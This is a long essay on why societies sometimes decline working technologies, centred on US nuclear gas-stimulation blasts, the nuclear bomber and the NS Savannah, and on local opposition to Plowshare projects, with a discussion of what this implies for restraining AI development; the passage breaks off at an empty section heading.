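# Why societies sometimes decline to deploy powerful technologies that work, and what this implies for AI

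## What it means to decline a technology that works

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that somebody could build and had reason to want. A gas well in western Colorado is one example. On 10 September 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, and the Austral Oil Company of Houston set off a nuclear device 8,425 feet underground, in sandstone too tight to let its natural gas flow. The blast, called Rulison, worked. Over 107 days of testing, the well produced 455 million cubic feet of gas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Rulison, Colorado, Site*, and the operators burned it off. The gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the AEC would not let Austral sell it. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) recounts that the company had spent nearly double its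 original estimate and earned nothing back.

Cases like this are relevant to a current debate about AI. Some people want governments or companies to hold back particular uses of AI, or the most powerful systems altogether. Others reply that societies never really give up a technology that works. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as giving one up.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, "or at least" on deploying it. That covers several different acts. A society can decline to do the research, as when opponents of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, held up the experiments that would have to come before any use. It can do the research and decline to build. The physicist Edward Teller drew up plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield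 of the Hiroshima weapon, but it was never built. A society can also build and test a technology but decline to deploy it, or put it into real use, as happened with Rulison. Or it can withdraw a product that people already buy and rely on, as happened with radium.

The difficulty of refusing a technology depends on its stage of development. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, since researchers mostly work in the open and want funding and prestige, and businesses avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules. That would favor refusing early, but at that stage hardly anyone outside the field knows there is something to refuse. Sandberg takes this difficulty from the literature on technology policy, where it is called the Collingridge dilemma.

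Building a technology is harder to separate from deploying it with AI than it was with nuclear explosives. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a few chips can run the result. The trained model is a file, about a terabyte for the largest models that anyone can download, and a government that deleted its copy might have no way to prove to a rival that no other copy existed. A state could decide not to dig canals with nuclear explosives and keep the explosives under guard, but a decision not to use a dangerous model is less secure once the model has been trained. Barnett concludes that a government serious about restraint would have to stop the training.

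### Three families of cases

The first family of cases is peaceful nuclear explosions, which are set off for construction, industry or science. Project Plowshare, the American programme of such explosions, began in 1957. Its planners hoped to dig harbours and canals, cut railway passes through mountains, create underground stores for gas and petroleum, and release oil and gas trapped in rock. "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card," Edward Teller told an Anchorage newspaper in 1959. The programme fired 35 nuclear explosives in 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973, but never deployed the technology. The government closed it at the end of the 1975 fiscal year.

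A reactor can run for a very long time on one load of fuel, so a nuclear-powered bomber could in principle stay in the air for days, and a nuclear-powered merchant ship could cross oceans without refuelling. The United States worked on the aircraft from 1946 until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. The nuclear-powered merchant ship *Savannah* carried passengers and cargo in the 1960s and was out of service by the early 1970s. Navies kept putting reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, so only some uses of nuclear propulsion ended.

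Radium products are an older and far more domestic example. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered the element in 1898, and within a few decades manufacturers were selling it in tonics, with promises of vigour and cures, and in a paint that made watch and instrument dials glow in the dark. Radium poisoned people who drank the tonics and women who painted the dials, and some of them died. The medicines had largely gone from American shops by the end of the 1930s, but the paint stayed in use for decades longer.

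Five mechanisms recur in these histories. One is cost, which is always relative to the alternatives, so a technology is easier to give up when a substitute provides the same benefit. Another is public opposition, from villagers near a test site to national campaigns. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make a project too risky to own, and more so if insurers decline to cover it. Consumer law limits what a firm may sell and what it may claim for the product. Treaties bind states, usually with some form of verification so that each party can check that the others are complying.

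Societies seldom decline a working technology for a single reason. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, a short official history, calls the use of nuclear explosions to stimulate natural gas production "technically feasible" and attributes the programme's end to both economic and environmental concerns. Drawing lessons for AI requires separating such causes, because AI developers may face one without the others.

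### Telling a refusal from a failure

Engineers drop most ideas because the ideas are bad, and a dropped bad idea is no evidence that societies can hold back. Three questions separate the cases that count:

1. Did the technology work, in the technical sense?
2. Did some actor expect to gain from it?
3. Did harm to other people, or rules made on their behalf, help to stop it?

For Rulison, the answer to each question is yes. The gas flowed, and private industry had contracted to pay 90 per cent of the $6.5 million bill, presumably because companies expected to benefit. The regulator kept the gas off the market because of what was in it. The word "help" in the last question is deliberately weak, because hardly any real case would qualify if harm to others had to be the only cause. In Rulison's case, price was also an obstacle.

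Other cases are harder to classify as technologies that worked. Radium paint did glow, but radium tonics cured nothing, though buyers believed in both. It is also doubtful whether the nuclear aircraft worked. Maas lists the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era among the things that treaties ended, and a 1977 international convention does forbid the military use of such methods. But Sandberg describes the cloud seeding of that war as limited and unreliable, and adds that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. If so, the states that joined the convention gave up little.

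The test draws heavily on the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation in which some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held off because of concerns about downsides that would not directly fall on that actor. The group wants to know when large, concrete incentives lose out to such concerns, which include ethical objections, risks to people with no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker does not believe in.

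AI Impacts' definition is stricter than the three questions in how it treats liability. Suppose a company stops selling a product because injured customers would sue. The courts have turned harm to other people into an expense for the company, so the company resists no temptation by avoiding it. On a strict reading, the definition would therefore exclude liability in the cases where it works best. The three questions include those cases because they ask about "rules made on their behalf". But this looser wording also includes cases where the decision-maker was only protecting its own money, which are evidence of how strong the rules are, not of anyone's conscience.

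AI Impacts' wider catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates resisted temptations from cases where people passed up a gain for some other reason, such as the periods when funding for AI research dried up. It lists nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible resisted temptation and puts Excalibur, an American scheme for a space-based missile-defence weapon, in the other category, though it has investigated neither. Maas, however, attributes Excalibur's abandonment to concerns over risk and treaty commitments, so even careful sources can disagree about whether a cancelled weapon was a resisted temptation.

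### Paths untaken, and why they are hard to see

Maas's survey is the broadest of these lists. Part of it covers delays. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody noticed the opportunity, and English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The rest covers technologies that people envisioned and then deliberately chose not to pursue or abandoned. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped "death dust", weapons meant to scatter radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. The United States put roughly half a billion copper needles into orbit to carry its radio communications, then abandoned the scheme.

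By the three questions above, a fair number of these cases are not refusals. The sawmill investors misread the law, and French hovertrains, by Maas's own account, failed because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. Maas includes such cases because the survey looks for anything that can stop a promising technology and that lawyers and governments might one day use. Fewer of the cases are relevant to the narrower question of whether concern for other people can stop a technology. Maas finds that restraint reflected genuine concern over risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure "in a few cases".

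The essay's more original argument is that the historical record undercounts refusals. People remember new weapons and failed arms treaties, but a machine that nobody built gets a brief mention, if anyone recorded it at all. Where a record does survive, later readers tend to misread the motive. They see that a technology never appeared and infer that it could never have worked, and that the people in charge would have raced to build it had they thought there was a chance.

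The land around Rulison shows how easily people could mistake a technology that was declined for one that failed. In 1971 the nuclear method had produced a working gas well there, but a regulator would not allow the gas to be sold. In recent years, gas companies have drilled the area extensively using hydrofracturing, which cracks the rock with fluid and sand pumped in at high pressure. A visitor who saw those wells would naturally assume that the nuclear method was a crank idea that engineering had left behind.

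The argument gives a reason to expect hidden refusals but no estimate of how many there are. People can also misremember failures as refusals, since those who championed a failed project have a motive to blame timid officials or hysterical neighbours rather than the engineering. Each case therefore needs checking against what its builders had demonstrated at the time and what its backers expected to earn. Maas still draws the modest conclusion that the record should temper pessimism about restraint, and lists several reasons why AI would be a harder case than most.

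### The case that refusal does not last, or does not count

The opposing view is that if something can be done, somebody will eventually do it. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a careful version of this the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because either someone reaches the same capability another way or general progress makes the neglected research so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

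Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as science continues to advance. No case from the last century can prove that such restraint is permanent, because a refusal that has lasted fifty years could still end. The same possibility makes the conjecture very hard to test.

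The conjecture also leaves more room for restraint than its name suggests. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Rulison can therefore be an example of restraint without contradicting the conjecture, since the AEC had the capability but did not allow the product. The conjecture does conflict with the view that societies can hold back when possessing a technology is itself dangerous, and Peter Barnett's point about copying implies that the strongest AI models are close to that category.

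Kevin Kelly's survey of past bans, *The Futility of Prohibition*, supports the pessimists about how long bans last. It finds that a few old prohibitions lasted for centuries and that later ones have become shorter as technology has sped up. But its chart includes only prohibitions that have ended. It leaves out a ban that began thirty years ago and still holds, so any recent ban it includes is short, which must account for some of the trend.

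A sharper objection is that the technologies societies have declined were not valuable enough to test their restraint. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that countries have restrained nuclear power, but think this proves little because coal, oil, gas and rivers could supply the same electricity at nearly the same cost. They argue that the real test is a technology with no replacement, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built and kept despite efforts to limit them. They also discount the refusal to clone humans, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any edge, so one generation of abstaining shows little. Where a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, they expect attempts to prevent it to fail, though people may manage to delay it or regulate its use. The three write for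 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. Luke Drago replies to their essay in *Technocalvinism*, where he rejects total determinism and holds that people can choose which technologies to bring forward first.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) responds to the objection that only worthless technologies go unbuilt. She grants that many machines go unmade because nobody wants them, but lists others that she guesses have substantial economic value and that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes genetically modified food, fracking, nuclear energy and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines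 from the 1970s to the 2000s. From these cases, and from discoveries that went unused even though nobody opposed them, Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Most of Grace's examples are delays, or refusals by some countries and not others, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil allow for delay. But if every refusal can be explained afterward by a good enough substitute or a slow enough payoff, their rule can never be proven wrong, and it can't predict the next case. Testing it requires estimating what a technology was worth before knowing whether people gave it up.

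A case can pass all three of the earlier questions and still not trouble the sceptics, because those who declined the technology may have expected to gain only a little from it. The size of the expected gain is a separate question, which for a gas well or a merchant ship can largely be answered in dollars.

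## Costs and cheaper substitutes: gas wells, aircraft and merchant ships

The gas Plowshare's planners hoped to free was worth a great deal of money. In 1973 a task force of federal officials, academics and gas-company staff estimated that three basins in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming held 600 trillion cubic feet of natural gas in rock too tight for ordinary wells. It thought new techniques might recover up to half of this, or more than twelve times what American wells produced in 1972. The country was already short of gas, and fifteen pipeline companies cut their deliveries in the winter of 1972–73. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported these figures in its 1974 review of what the nuclear method had cost and produced.

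Large companies took the idea seriously. Mobil, Shell and Texaco were among about eighteen firms that helped plan Bronco, a proposed nuclear blast to recover oil from shale, according to Beck, Edwards and King (2011), in *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs*. Bronco never went beyond exploratory drilling, but three nuclear blasts to produce natural gas did go ahead, and they show how the method performed financially.

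### How a blast frees gas

Natural gas sits in the pores of rock, and a well collects the gas that seeps through the rock to the hole. In tight rock, very little gas gets through. An ordinary well is several inches wide, but a nuclear explosion at the bottom makes it, in effect, several hundred feet wide.

Within microseconds the explosion creates a spherical cavity full of hot gas at extreme pressure. The cavity grows until its pressure matches the weight of the ground above. As it cools, molten rock runs to the floor, and soon the roof begins to fall in. Rock keeps falling until the roof can support itself, leaving a tall column of rubble that engineers call a chimney. The shock also cracks the surrounding rock. Gas seeps through the cracks into the chimney, and a new well drilled into the top of the chimney collects it.

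The cracks matter as much as the chimney. If the weight of the ground closes them, gas from farther out can no longer reach the well. Officials at the AEC and the federal Bureau of Mines looked at the same test results from the first two shots and disagreed about whether this was already happening.

### Three wells and no sales

The AEC and the El Paso Natural Gas Company fired Gasbuggy in New Mexico on 10 December 1967. The explosion had the force of 29,000 tons of TNT and made a chimney 333 feet high, within a foot of the prediction. Before the shot, the partners had forecast 3.7 billion cubic feet of gas, but after testing the well they expected only 900 million over twenty years. That was still more than five times what ordinary wells nearby produced.

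The gas was also of poor quality. *Survey of Gas Quality Results from Three Gas-Well-Stimulation Experiments by Nuclear Explosions* (Tewles, 1979) found that only 39 per cent of the dry gas in the Gasbuggy chimney was methane at the start. Most of the rest was carbon dioxide, which the heat had driven out of the rock, and hydrogen. The gas improved as operators drew it off and fresh gas flowed in. Tritium was a harder problem because it becomes part of the methane itself, as ordinary hydrogen does, so no filter can remove it. Although the weapons designers had tried to keep leftover radiation low, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* describes the tritium concentration as undesirably high, and El Paso never sold any of the gas.

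Rulison, two years later, went better. The explosion raised the well's expected output to about five times that of nearby wells, although it reached less than a quarter of the gas-bearing rock. Sources disagree about why Austral sold none of this gas. Pell writes that the AEC would not permit a sale, but the AEC told GAO in 1974 that it had neither allowed nor forbidden one, because nobody had applied. The agency would have had to change its regulations before it could license a sale, and an official at one of the gas companies involved said that his firm would not apply until commercial use looked imminent. GAO's account is probably more reliable, because it was written at the time and drew on the AEC's own information. If it is right, rules about radioactivity did keep the gas off the market, but the owners never sought a license, presumably because the gas from a single well was not worth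 the effort.

For Rio Blanco, on 17 May 1973, engineers stacked three nuclear explosives in one hole and fired them together, hoping to open a much thicker layer of rock. American designers had developed a special explosive for the purpose, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998). It was less than eight inches wide, which made the hole cheaper to drill, and it produced under a fifth of a gram of tritium. The AEC predicted 20 to 25 billion cubic feet of gas over twenty years, but in testing, gas came only from the top chimney. Operators later drilled a second well to the bottom chimney, and by the end of 1974 they had flared about 125 million cubic feet from the two, by Tewles's figures. Then strontium-90, a dangerous fission product, turned up in the samples, and according to Pell the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not allow a sale.

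| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 29 kilotons | 43 kilotons | 3 × 30 kilotons |
| Total cost | $5.7 million | about $8 million | about $8.4 million |
| Share paid by industry | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Gas forecast before the shot (cubic feet) | 3.7 billion | 1.7–7.1 billion | 20–25 billion |
| Forecast after testing (cubic feet) | 0.9 billion | 2–6 billion | none by early 1974 |

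These are GAO's figures. A later fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site gives slightly different yields of 40 kilotons for Rulison and 33 kilotons for each Rio Blanco explosive.

By 1974 government and industry had put about $82 million into nuclear gas stimulation. The U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would return 15 to 40 per cent of that, which implies a loss of roughly $49 million to $70 million. That figure excludes later costs such as monitoring, which the department still carries out at Rulison and Rio Blanco and will continue "in perpetuity", according to Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's nuclear fracking legacy*.

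### Who was willing to pay

Industry paid a larger share of the cost with each shot. This fitted the AEC's policy, since its officials believed, as Pell describes, that new nuclear ventures would succeed if private companies carried the technical and financial risks. By 1974 the agency had no plans to fund another experiment like Rio Blanco, though it could still provide and fire the explosives for companies that paid. It also had not decided whether to request money for Wagon Wheel, a plan to set off five 100-kiloton explosives one after another in a Wyoming well. AEC officials thought that firing in sequence was the cheapest way to produce gas, so the programme was stalling before it reached the version most likely to be profitable.

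A company that wanted to continue would have had to pay most of the cost of another experiment, for gas it might never be able to sell. It also had no assurance of a business afterwards, because the law allowed the AEC to conduct experiments but not to sell blasts commercially, and bills to change this had failed in 1968, 1969 and 1972. Those terms alone could have driven firms away. But Rio Blanco's poor results arrived at the same time, and the official who told GAO that his company was waiting also said those results had been a disappointment, so the evidence does not show how much each factor mattered.

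The U.S. Department of Energy says the programme ended at the close of the 1975 fiscal year, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* gives 1977. The dates may differ because, in Nordyke's account, officials ran the programme down quickly after the last Rio Blanco tests in December 1974, but it formally ended in 1977.

### What nuclear gas would have cost

Losses on three experiments do not show that the method could never have been profitable. AEC officials told GAO that they had designed the shots as technical experiments and had believed, even before Gasbuggy, that a single explosive per well would be uneconomic. The cost of the gas once companies were producing it on a large scale would be a better test of profitability.

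The 1973 task force forecast what gas from Wyoming's Green River Basin would cost at the wellhead in 1980, allowing investors a 15 per cent return. It put nuclear gas at 66 cents per thousand cubic feet and gas from massive hydraulic fracturing, which is hydrofracturing on a much larger scale, at 63 cents. Both looked cheap enough to compete with gas made from coal or brought from Alaska. GAO calculated that gas from the Rockies could do so at wellhead costs of 70 cents to $1.40, depending on the market.

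Three cents is a small gap, and the forecasts were rough, but the nuclear figure left out another ten cents for surface equipment. Including it widens the gap in the Green River Basin to thirteen cents. Nuclear gas came up too hot for a pipeline, and operators would have had to cool it, strip out the carbon dioxide and remove water that contained tritium. The task force assumed that they would pipe this water to disposal sites up to 200 miles away.

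Much of that difference was the cost of safety. The water was 20 to 150 times as radioactive as the international drinking water standard allowed. The operators at Gasbuggy and Rulison had disposed of it by spraying it into the burning gas. This was cheap but released the tritium into the air. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory thought evaporating the water was undesirable on a commercial scale and the pipelines were too expensive, but they had not settled on another method. At Rio Blanco, the AEC also looked for alternatives to burning off gas during tests and found that they would have more than doubled the cost of the experiment.

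GAO varied the task force's assumptions. In the best case for both methods, nuclear gas would cost 51 cents and hydraulic gas 63 cents. In the worst case, they would cost $1.10 and 89 cents. The best case for nuclear gas assumed that the cracks would stay open, that producers would need no extra surface equipment, and that a 100-kiloton explosive would cost $250,000. The AEC's last published estimate, from 1964, was $450,000. Explosives made up about half of the investment in a well, and only the AEC could supply them, so the price of the gas depended heavily on what a government agency decided to charge.

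Hydraulic fracturing was still far from a proven substitute. Drillers had used it for years elsewhere, but nobody had yet tried the massive version in the tight Rocky Mountain formations, where clay and sand could swell on contact with water and block the gas. Federal funding for it began only in the 1974 fiscal year, by which time the AEC had spent $33.7 million on the nuclear method. The AEC's chairman complained to GAO that its review would make nuclear stimulation look worse than its rival merely because researchers had studied the rival too little to discover its problems. His complaint had some merit, but the funding shifted anyway. *ERDA Research in Fracturing Technologies* (Komar, 1976) lists nuclear, explosive and "more recently" massive hydraulic fracturing among the methods with which one federal energy research centre had experience. The promise of a substitute weakened the case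 for continuing with the nuclear method before anyone had shown that the substitute would work in the same rock.

Nuclear blasting for gas also threatened a more valuable resource, the oil shale that lay above much of the gas. An official at the Department of the Interior believed that the high-grade shale could yield 300 billion barrels of oil, with about six times the heating value of all the gas that either method might recover. The department feared that the blasts would collapse underground mines. The AEC replied that good planning could prevent this, and its studies after Rio Blanco had found no significant damage to the shale. But the federal government owned most of the area and had both resources to lease, so it had reason to be cautious.

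All of this was harder at the scale of a full programme, which the task force envisaged as 5,680 wells and 29,680 nuclear explosives over 35 to 65 years. Before Rio Blanco, everyone within about 7.5 miles had to leave, and crews cleared eight mines up to 53 miles away. AEC officials expected to follow much the same routine in commercial use, perhaps four times a year in a given area, and to compensate the people they moved. At Rulison the government had already paid $155,676 to settle 326 claims for damage to buildings. Such sums were small for a single shot, but the total over thousands of wells is hard to estimate.

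So the two explanations, cost and concern about harm, overlap. Some of the cost was unrelated to safety, because the cracks might close and much of the gas lay too deep for a single blast to reach. The rest came from a decision not to let tritium escape, even though the expected doses were tiny. Nordyke, who had worked at Livermore, writes that projected exposure from using the gas was less than one per cent of natural background radiation, but that by the early 1970s the American public would hardly accept any product with radioactivity in it. In 1974 Colorado's voters also gave themselves a say over further blasts. Pell quotes a federal energy official who told a 1976 conference that the method was "not commercially attractive" and that public acceptance mattered just as much.

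### Why a reactor needs a large vehicle

In a vehicle, safety and cost are even harder to separate. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that can kill anyone close to it, so a crew needs heavy shielding. The shielding's weight does not shrink in proportion to the reactor.

Shrinking a reactor reduces its power by a larger proportion than the weight of its shield. If ten centimetres of concrete stop half the radiation that enters them, a reactor with half the power needs only ten centimetres less concrete, however thick the original shield was. For a spherical reactor one metre in radius, a shield two metres thick weighs about 260 tonnes. A reactor half as wide, with the same power per litre, produces an eighth of the power and needs 1.7 metres of concrete, which still weighs more than 100 tonnes. The power has fallen by seven-eighths, but the weight of the shield has fallen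 by only about three-fifths. Real designers use better materials and shapes, but they face the same difficulty. A large ship can easily carry such a shield, but on an aircraft it may leave little capacity for anything else.

The extreme case is the Nucleon, a car that Ford presented as a scale model in the late 1950s. It was meant to run on a small reactor behind the passengers. The design depended on far lighter reactors and shielding, which nobody invented, and Ford never built a working version. The Nucleon appears in many histories of the atomic age, but it is not an example of restraint, because there was no working technology to decline.

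### The aircraft that never flew on its reactor

The nuclear-powered bomber got much further. When GAO audited the Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme in 1963, it put the total cost at $1,040 million over fifteen years. The Air Force paid $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy $14 million. The programme produced a good deal of research on reactors, materials and shielding, some of which the AEC said was useful for space programmes. But it never progressed from ground tests of the engines to a prototype aircraft.

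GAO blamed part of this on the programme's sponsors, who kept changing their minds. The programme alternated between general research and an urgent effort to build a weapon, and in 1956 the Air Force cancelled the specific bomber that the engines were for. Contractors built facilities for one plan that the next did not need. About $17 million went into major facilities that engineers used little or not at all for their intended purpose, including an $8 million building in Idaho for testing flight engines. A dispute over who would pay for a reactor accident may also have delayed some early experiments. The AEC once waited more than two years for a decision it needed from the Department of Defense. The agency warned that it would be "deplorable" to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then learn that the military had no requirement for one.

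The main advantage of a nuclear-powered bomber was its endurance, which would have kept it within reach of its targets and safe from an attack on its base. But by 1961 the United States had long-range missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and missile-carrying submarines that could hide at sea for weeks. President Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful nuclear aircraft was still a remote prospect, and ended the work.

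The aircraft is a weak example of refusal, judged by the three questions that separate a refusal from a failure. The engines worked but the aircraft was never built, so saying that the technology worked is generous. The Air Force wanted it at first, but less and less as missiles improved. The stated reasons for ending the programme show little concern for people outside it, though a crash would have scattered radioactive material over people living below.

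Safety affected the decision indirectly, through the weight of the shielding. Designers could reduce that weight by putting more of the shielding around the crew and less around the reactor, but then anyone who serviced the aircraft on the ground would receive a higher dose of radiation. A government that cared less about its airmen and mechanics could have used a lighter shield and flown sooner. Engineers who worked on a nuclear-powered missile had far less of this problem because it carried no crew. Even so, the aircraft was mostly a difficult engineering project overtaken by something better, so it is not strong evidence that societies can restrain themselves.

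### A working ship that could not pay

The *Savannah*, in contrast, plainly worked. According to *N.S. Savannah History*, a US Maritime Administration leaflet, the ship sailed 454,675 miles on 163 pounds of uranium. It spent three years visiting ports as an experiment and a showpiece, then five as a cargo ship, before the government took it out of service in 1970.

An oil-burning ship would have used nearly 29 million gallons of fuel, or about 690,000 barrels, over the same distance. Adams (2010), in *Nuclear power at sea*, puts the world price of oil in 1972 at less than $3 a barrel, so the reactor saved about $2 million worth of oil over the ship's whole career. The *Savannah* had cost about $47 million to build, more than half of it for the reactor and its fuel.

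The design made matters worse because the government wanted an advertisement for peaceful atomic energy. The ship had a yacht-like hull, staterooms for important guests, a dance floor and a swimming pool, which used space or money that a freight company would have spent on cargo. As the only ship of its kind, it also needed its own training, spare parts and maintenance base. Adams, a former nuclear submarine engineer who campaigns for nuclear power, thinks the *Savannah* might have competed after the price of oil quadrupled in the two years that followed. But even at $12 a barrel, the oil it saved over eight years would have been worth only about $8 million. A plainer ship that spent more time at sea would have done better, though it would still have needed to recover the cost of a reactor.

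Later designers concluded that nuclear power suited large ships, as the shielding also suggests. Davis (2019), in *Smorgasbord or Specialty?*, explains that they had first hoped to offer a range of reactors for ordinary ships. They gave this up because the *Savannah*'s plant was too large for existing designs, and because insurance, construction and nuclear-trained crews were so expensive. Crew pay had become a particular problem after labour disputes on the *Savannah* in the early 1960s. From the mid-1960s, American designers concentrated on very large ships, whose cargo might cover these expenses. The alternative was a very fast ship that could charge a premium.

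Some of the expense came from safety. The crew needed special training, someone had to cover liability for an accident, and diplomats had to negotiate dozens of agreements before foreign ports would admit nuclear ships. But these safety requirements seem to have mattered less than those for the gas wells, because even without them the *Savannah* would have been an expensive way to save a small amount of cheap oil.

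In studies for Congress between 2005 and 2007, which Adams summarises, the US Navy found that nuclear power at sea would break even with oil at between $70 and $225 a barrel, depending on the vessel and how it operated. Submarines and aircraft carriers were exceptions, because a reactor gave them enough of an advantage to be worth having even when oil was cheap. A diesel submarine has to take in air to run its engines, while a nuclear one can stay submerged for months. Navies accepted the shielding, the specially trained crews and the risk of accidents because no other engine could do the same job. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil would predict this pattern, since navies kept reactors for work that oil could not do, while merchant shipping gave them up because it could use oil instead.

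## Public opposition and the power to refuse a site

A nuclear ship needs a harbour that will let it in, and a nuclear blast needs land, so both depend on people who live nearby and may gain very little. In the 1960s and 1970s, such people objected to several American blasts and to a Japanese ship. Their numbers and anger helped, but it mattered more whether the promoter still needed something that the objectors, or officials who answered to them, could withhold.

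### Two projects that never got their land

The AEC meant Project Chariot to be Plowshare's first demonstration. In 1958 it proposed to blast a harbour half a mile long out of the coast at Cape Thompson, in north-west Alaska. The early design called for explosives totalling 2.4 megatons, which the AEC had cut to 280 kilotons by November 1960. Edward Teller toured Alaska to promote the harbour, promising it would help open up coal deposits. According to *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), a history of Plowshare in the magazine Distillations, this puzzled local people, because the harbour would be frozen for nine months of the year and only dog teams could reach the coal.

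The Inupiat village of Point Hope was about 30 miles from the site, and its residents hunted caribou on the land, though the AEC described the site as far from any human habitation. The residents knew about the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954, which was much stronger than its designers expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands. They set up a village council and wrote letters that questioned the AEC's right to use the land. In March 1960 they met AEC representatives. Pell recounts that one resident, Kitty Kinneeveauk, told them, "I'm pretty sure you don't like to see your homeland blasted."

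None of this gave the village a veto. Biologists at the University of Alaska were more effective when they objected that the AEC had no plan to study the area's ecology. The AEC responded by paying for the studies, presumably because it expected the results to be reassuring. It set up a committee under one of its own ecologists, John Wolfe, and hired university scientists to do much of the work. Many people now regard the resulting 42 studies, which filled 1,200 pages, as the first environmental impact statement.

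The results showed that the Inupiat villagers already carried raised levels of radioactivity in their bodies, although nobody had set off a nuclear explosion near them. Lichens have no roots and take their nutrients from rain and dust, so they had been collecting fallout from weapons tests all over the world. Caribou ate the lichens, and the Inupiat ate the caribou. A blast at Cape Thompson would have dropped fresh fallout on the lichens. The finding also weakened the AEC's case for a remote site, because people who live off the land can take in more fallout than city residents who buy their food.

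Conservationists and a national association for American Indian affairs sided with the villagers and biologists, and by 1962 the AEC had put Chariot on hold indefinitely. Pell writes that the agency never formally cancelled the project, though the U.S. Department of Energy says it did.

The opponents also had some luck. The United States and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 until September 1961, so the AEC could not have fired the Chariot explosives then, and the biologists had time to work. In July 1962, the AEC's Sedan test blasted an enormous crater in the Nevada desert. Teller had struggled to justify the Alaskan harbour except as proof that it could be done, and Sedan proved much the same thing, so the AEC lost little by giving up Chariot.

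In Pennsylvania, the Columbia Gas company proposed Project Ketch, a plan to explode a 24-kiloton device 3,300 feet under Sproul State Forest and store about 465 million cubic feet of natural gas in the resulting chimney of broken rock. Opponents had more definite leverage here because the company had to apply for a lease to use the state forest. The company had reason to be hopeful, since Maurice Goddard, of the state's forest department, wrote in support of the plan in August 1967.

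The people who lived nearby had less to gain. "If Successful, 'Ketch' will Employ 2 to 4 Men," a local headline read. Another newspaper wrote that strip-mining companies had promised the same economic benefits twenty years earlier, and that taxpayers were now paying to repair the damage. The county's central labour union, which might have welcomed an industrial project, gave the county commissioners a petition against it with 4,600 signatures. A group called People Against Ketch printed pamphlets and led a caravan of visitors to the site.

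The AEC and Columbia Gas held public meetings to win people over. At one, at Penn State University in April 1968, the audience questioned the panel for more than three and a half hours. Within three months Columbia Gas withdrew its application for the lease, so the state never had to refuse it. The company may also have had technical doubts, because the Gasbuggy test the previous December had left questions about how the rock would fracture. But the timing suggests that public opposition was the main reason it withdrew.

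### Rulison, where the company already had its lease

Austral Oil did not need the state of Colorado's approval for the Rulison blast in 1969 because it already had a lease on private land. Claude Hayward, the potato farmer who owned the land, was one person who might have refused. His granddaughter told Aspen Journalism that he signed the contract only after government and company men had plied him with whiskey. Under the contract, he was to receive $100 a month from the well's profits, but the well never made a profit, so he was never paid.

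Opponents' only remaining option was the courts. Legal challenges and worries about safety delayed the blast from May to September, and bad weather delayed it a few more days. Opponents asked for three injunctions and got none. Tom Lamm, a Denver lawyer, took the final appeal to Justice Thurgood Marshall at the Supreme Court and lost. According to Lederer's *Project Wagon Wheel*, reporters told Lamm as he left the building that the bomb had just gone off.

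Colorado Public Radio's *Want To Trigger A Nuke In Colorado?* describes how a dozen protesters tried to stop the blast by hiking into the exclusion zone in small groups. One group set off a smoke flare so that the AEC would know people were there. Helicopters came to clear the protesters out, but the AEC fired the device with some of them still inside. The shock wave threw Chester McQueary and his companions six to eight inches into the air.

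Opponents went back to court to stop Austral from burning off the gas. In March 1970 a federal judge ruled that the burning did not threaten public health, but the opponents did win standing, the right to bring such a case. An appeals court had earlier denied standing to citizens who challenged nuclear tests, so the AEC had been able to defeat them without defending its safety calculations.

### What the environmental impact law added

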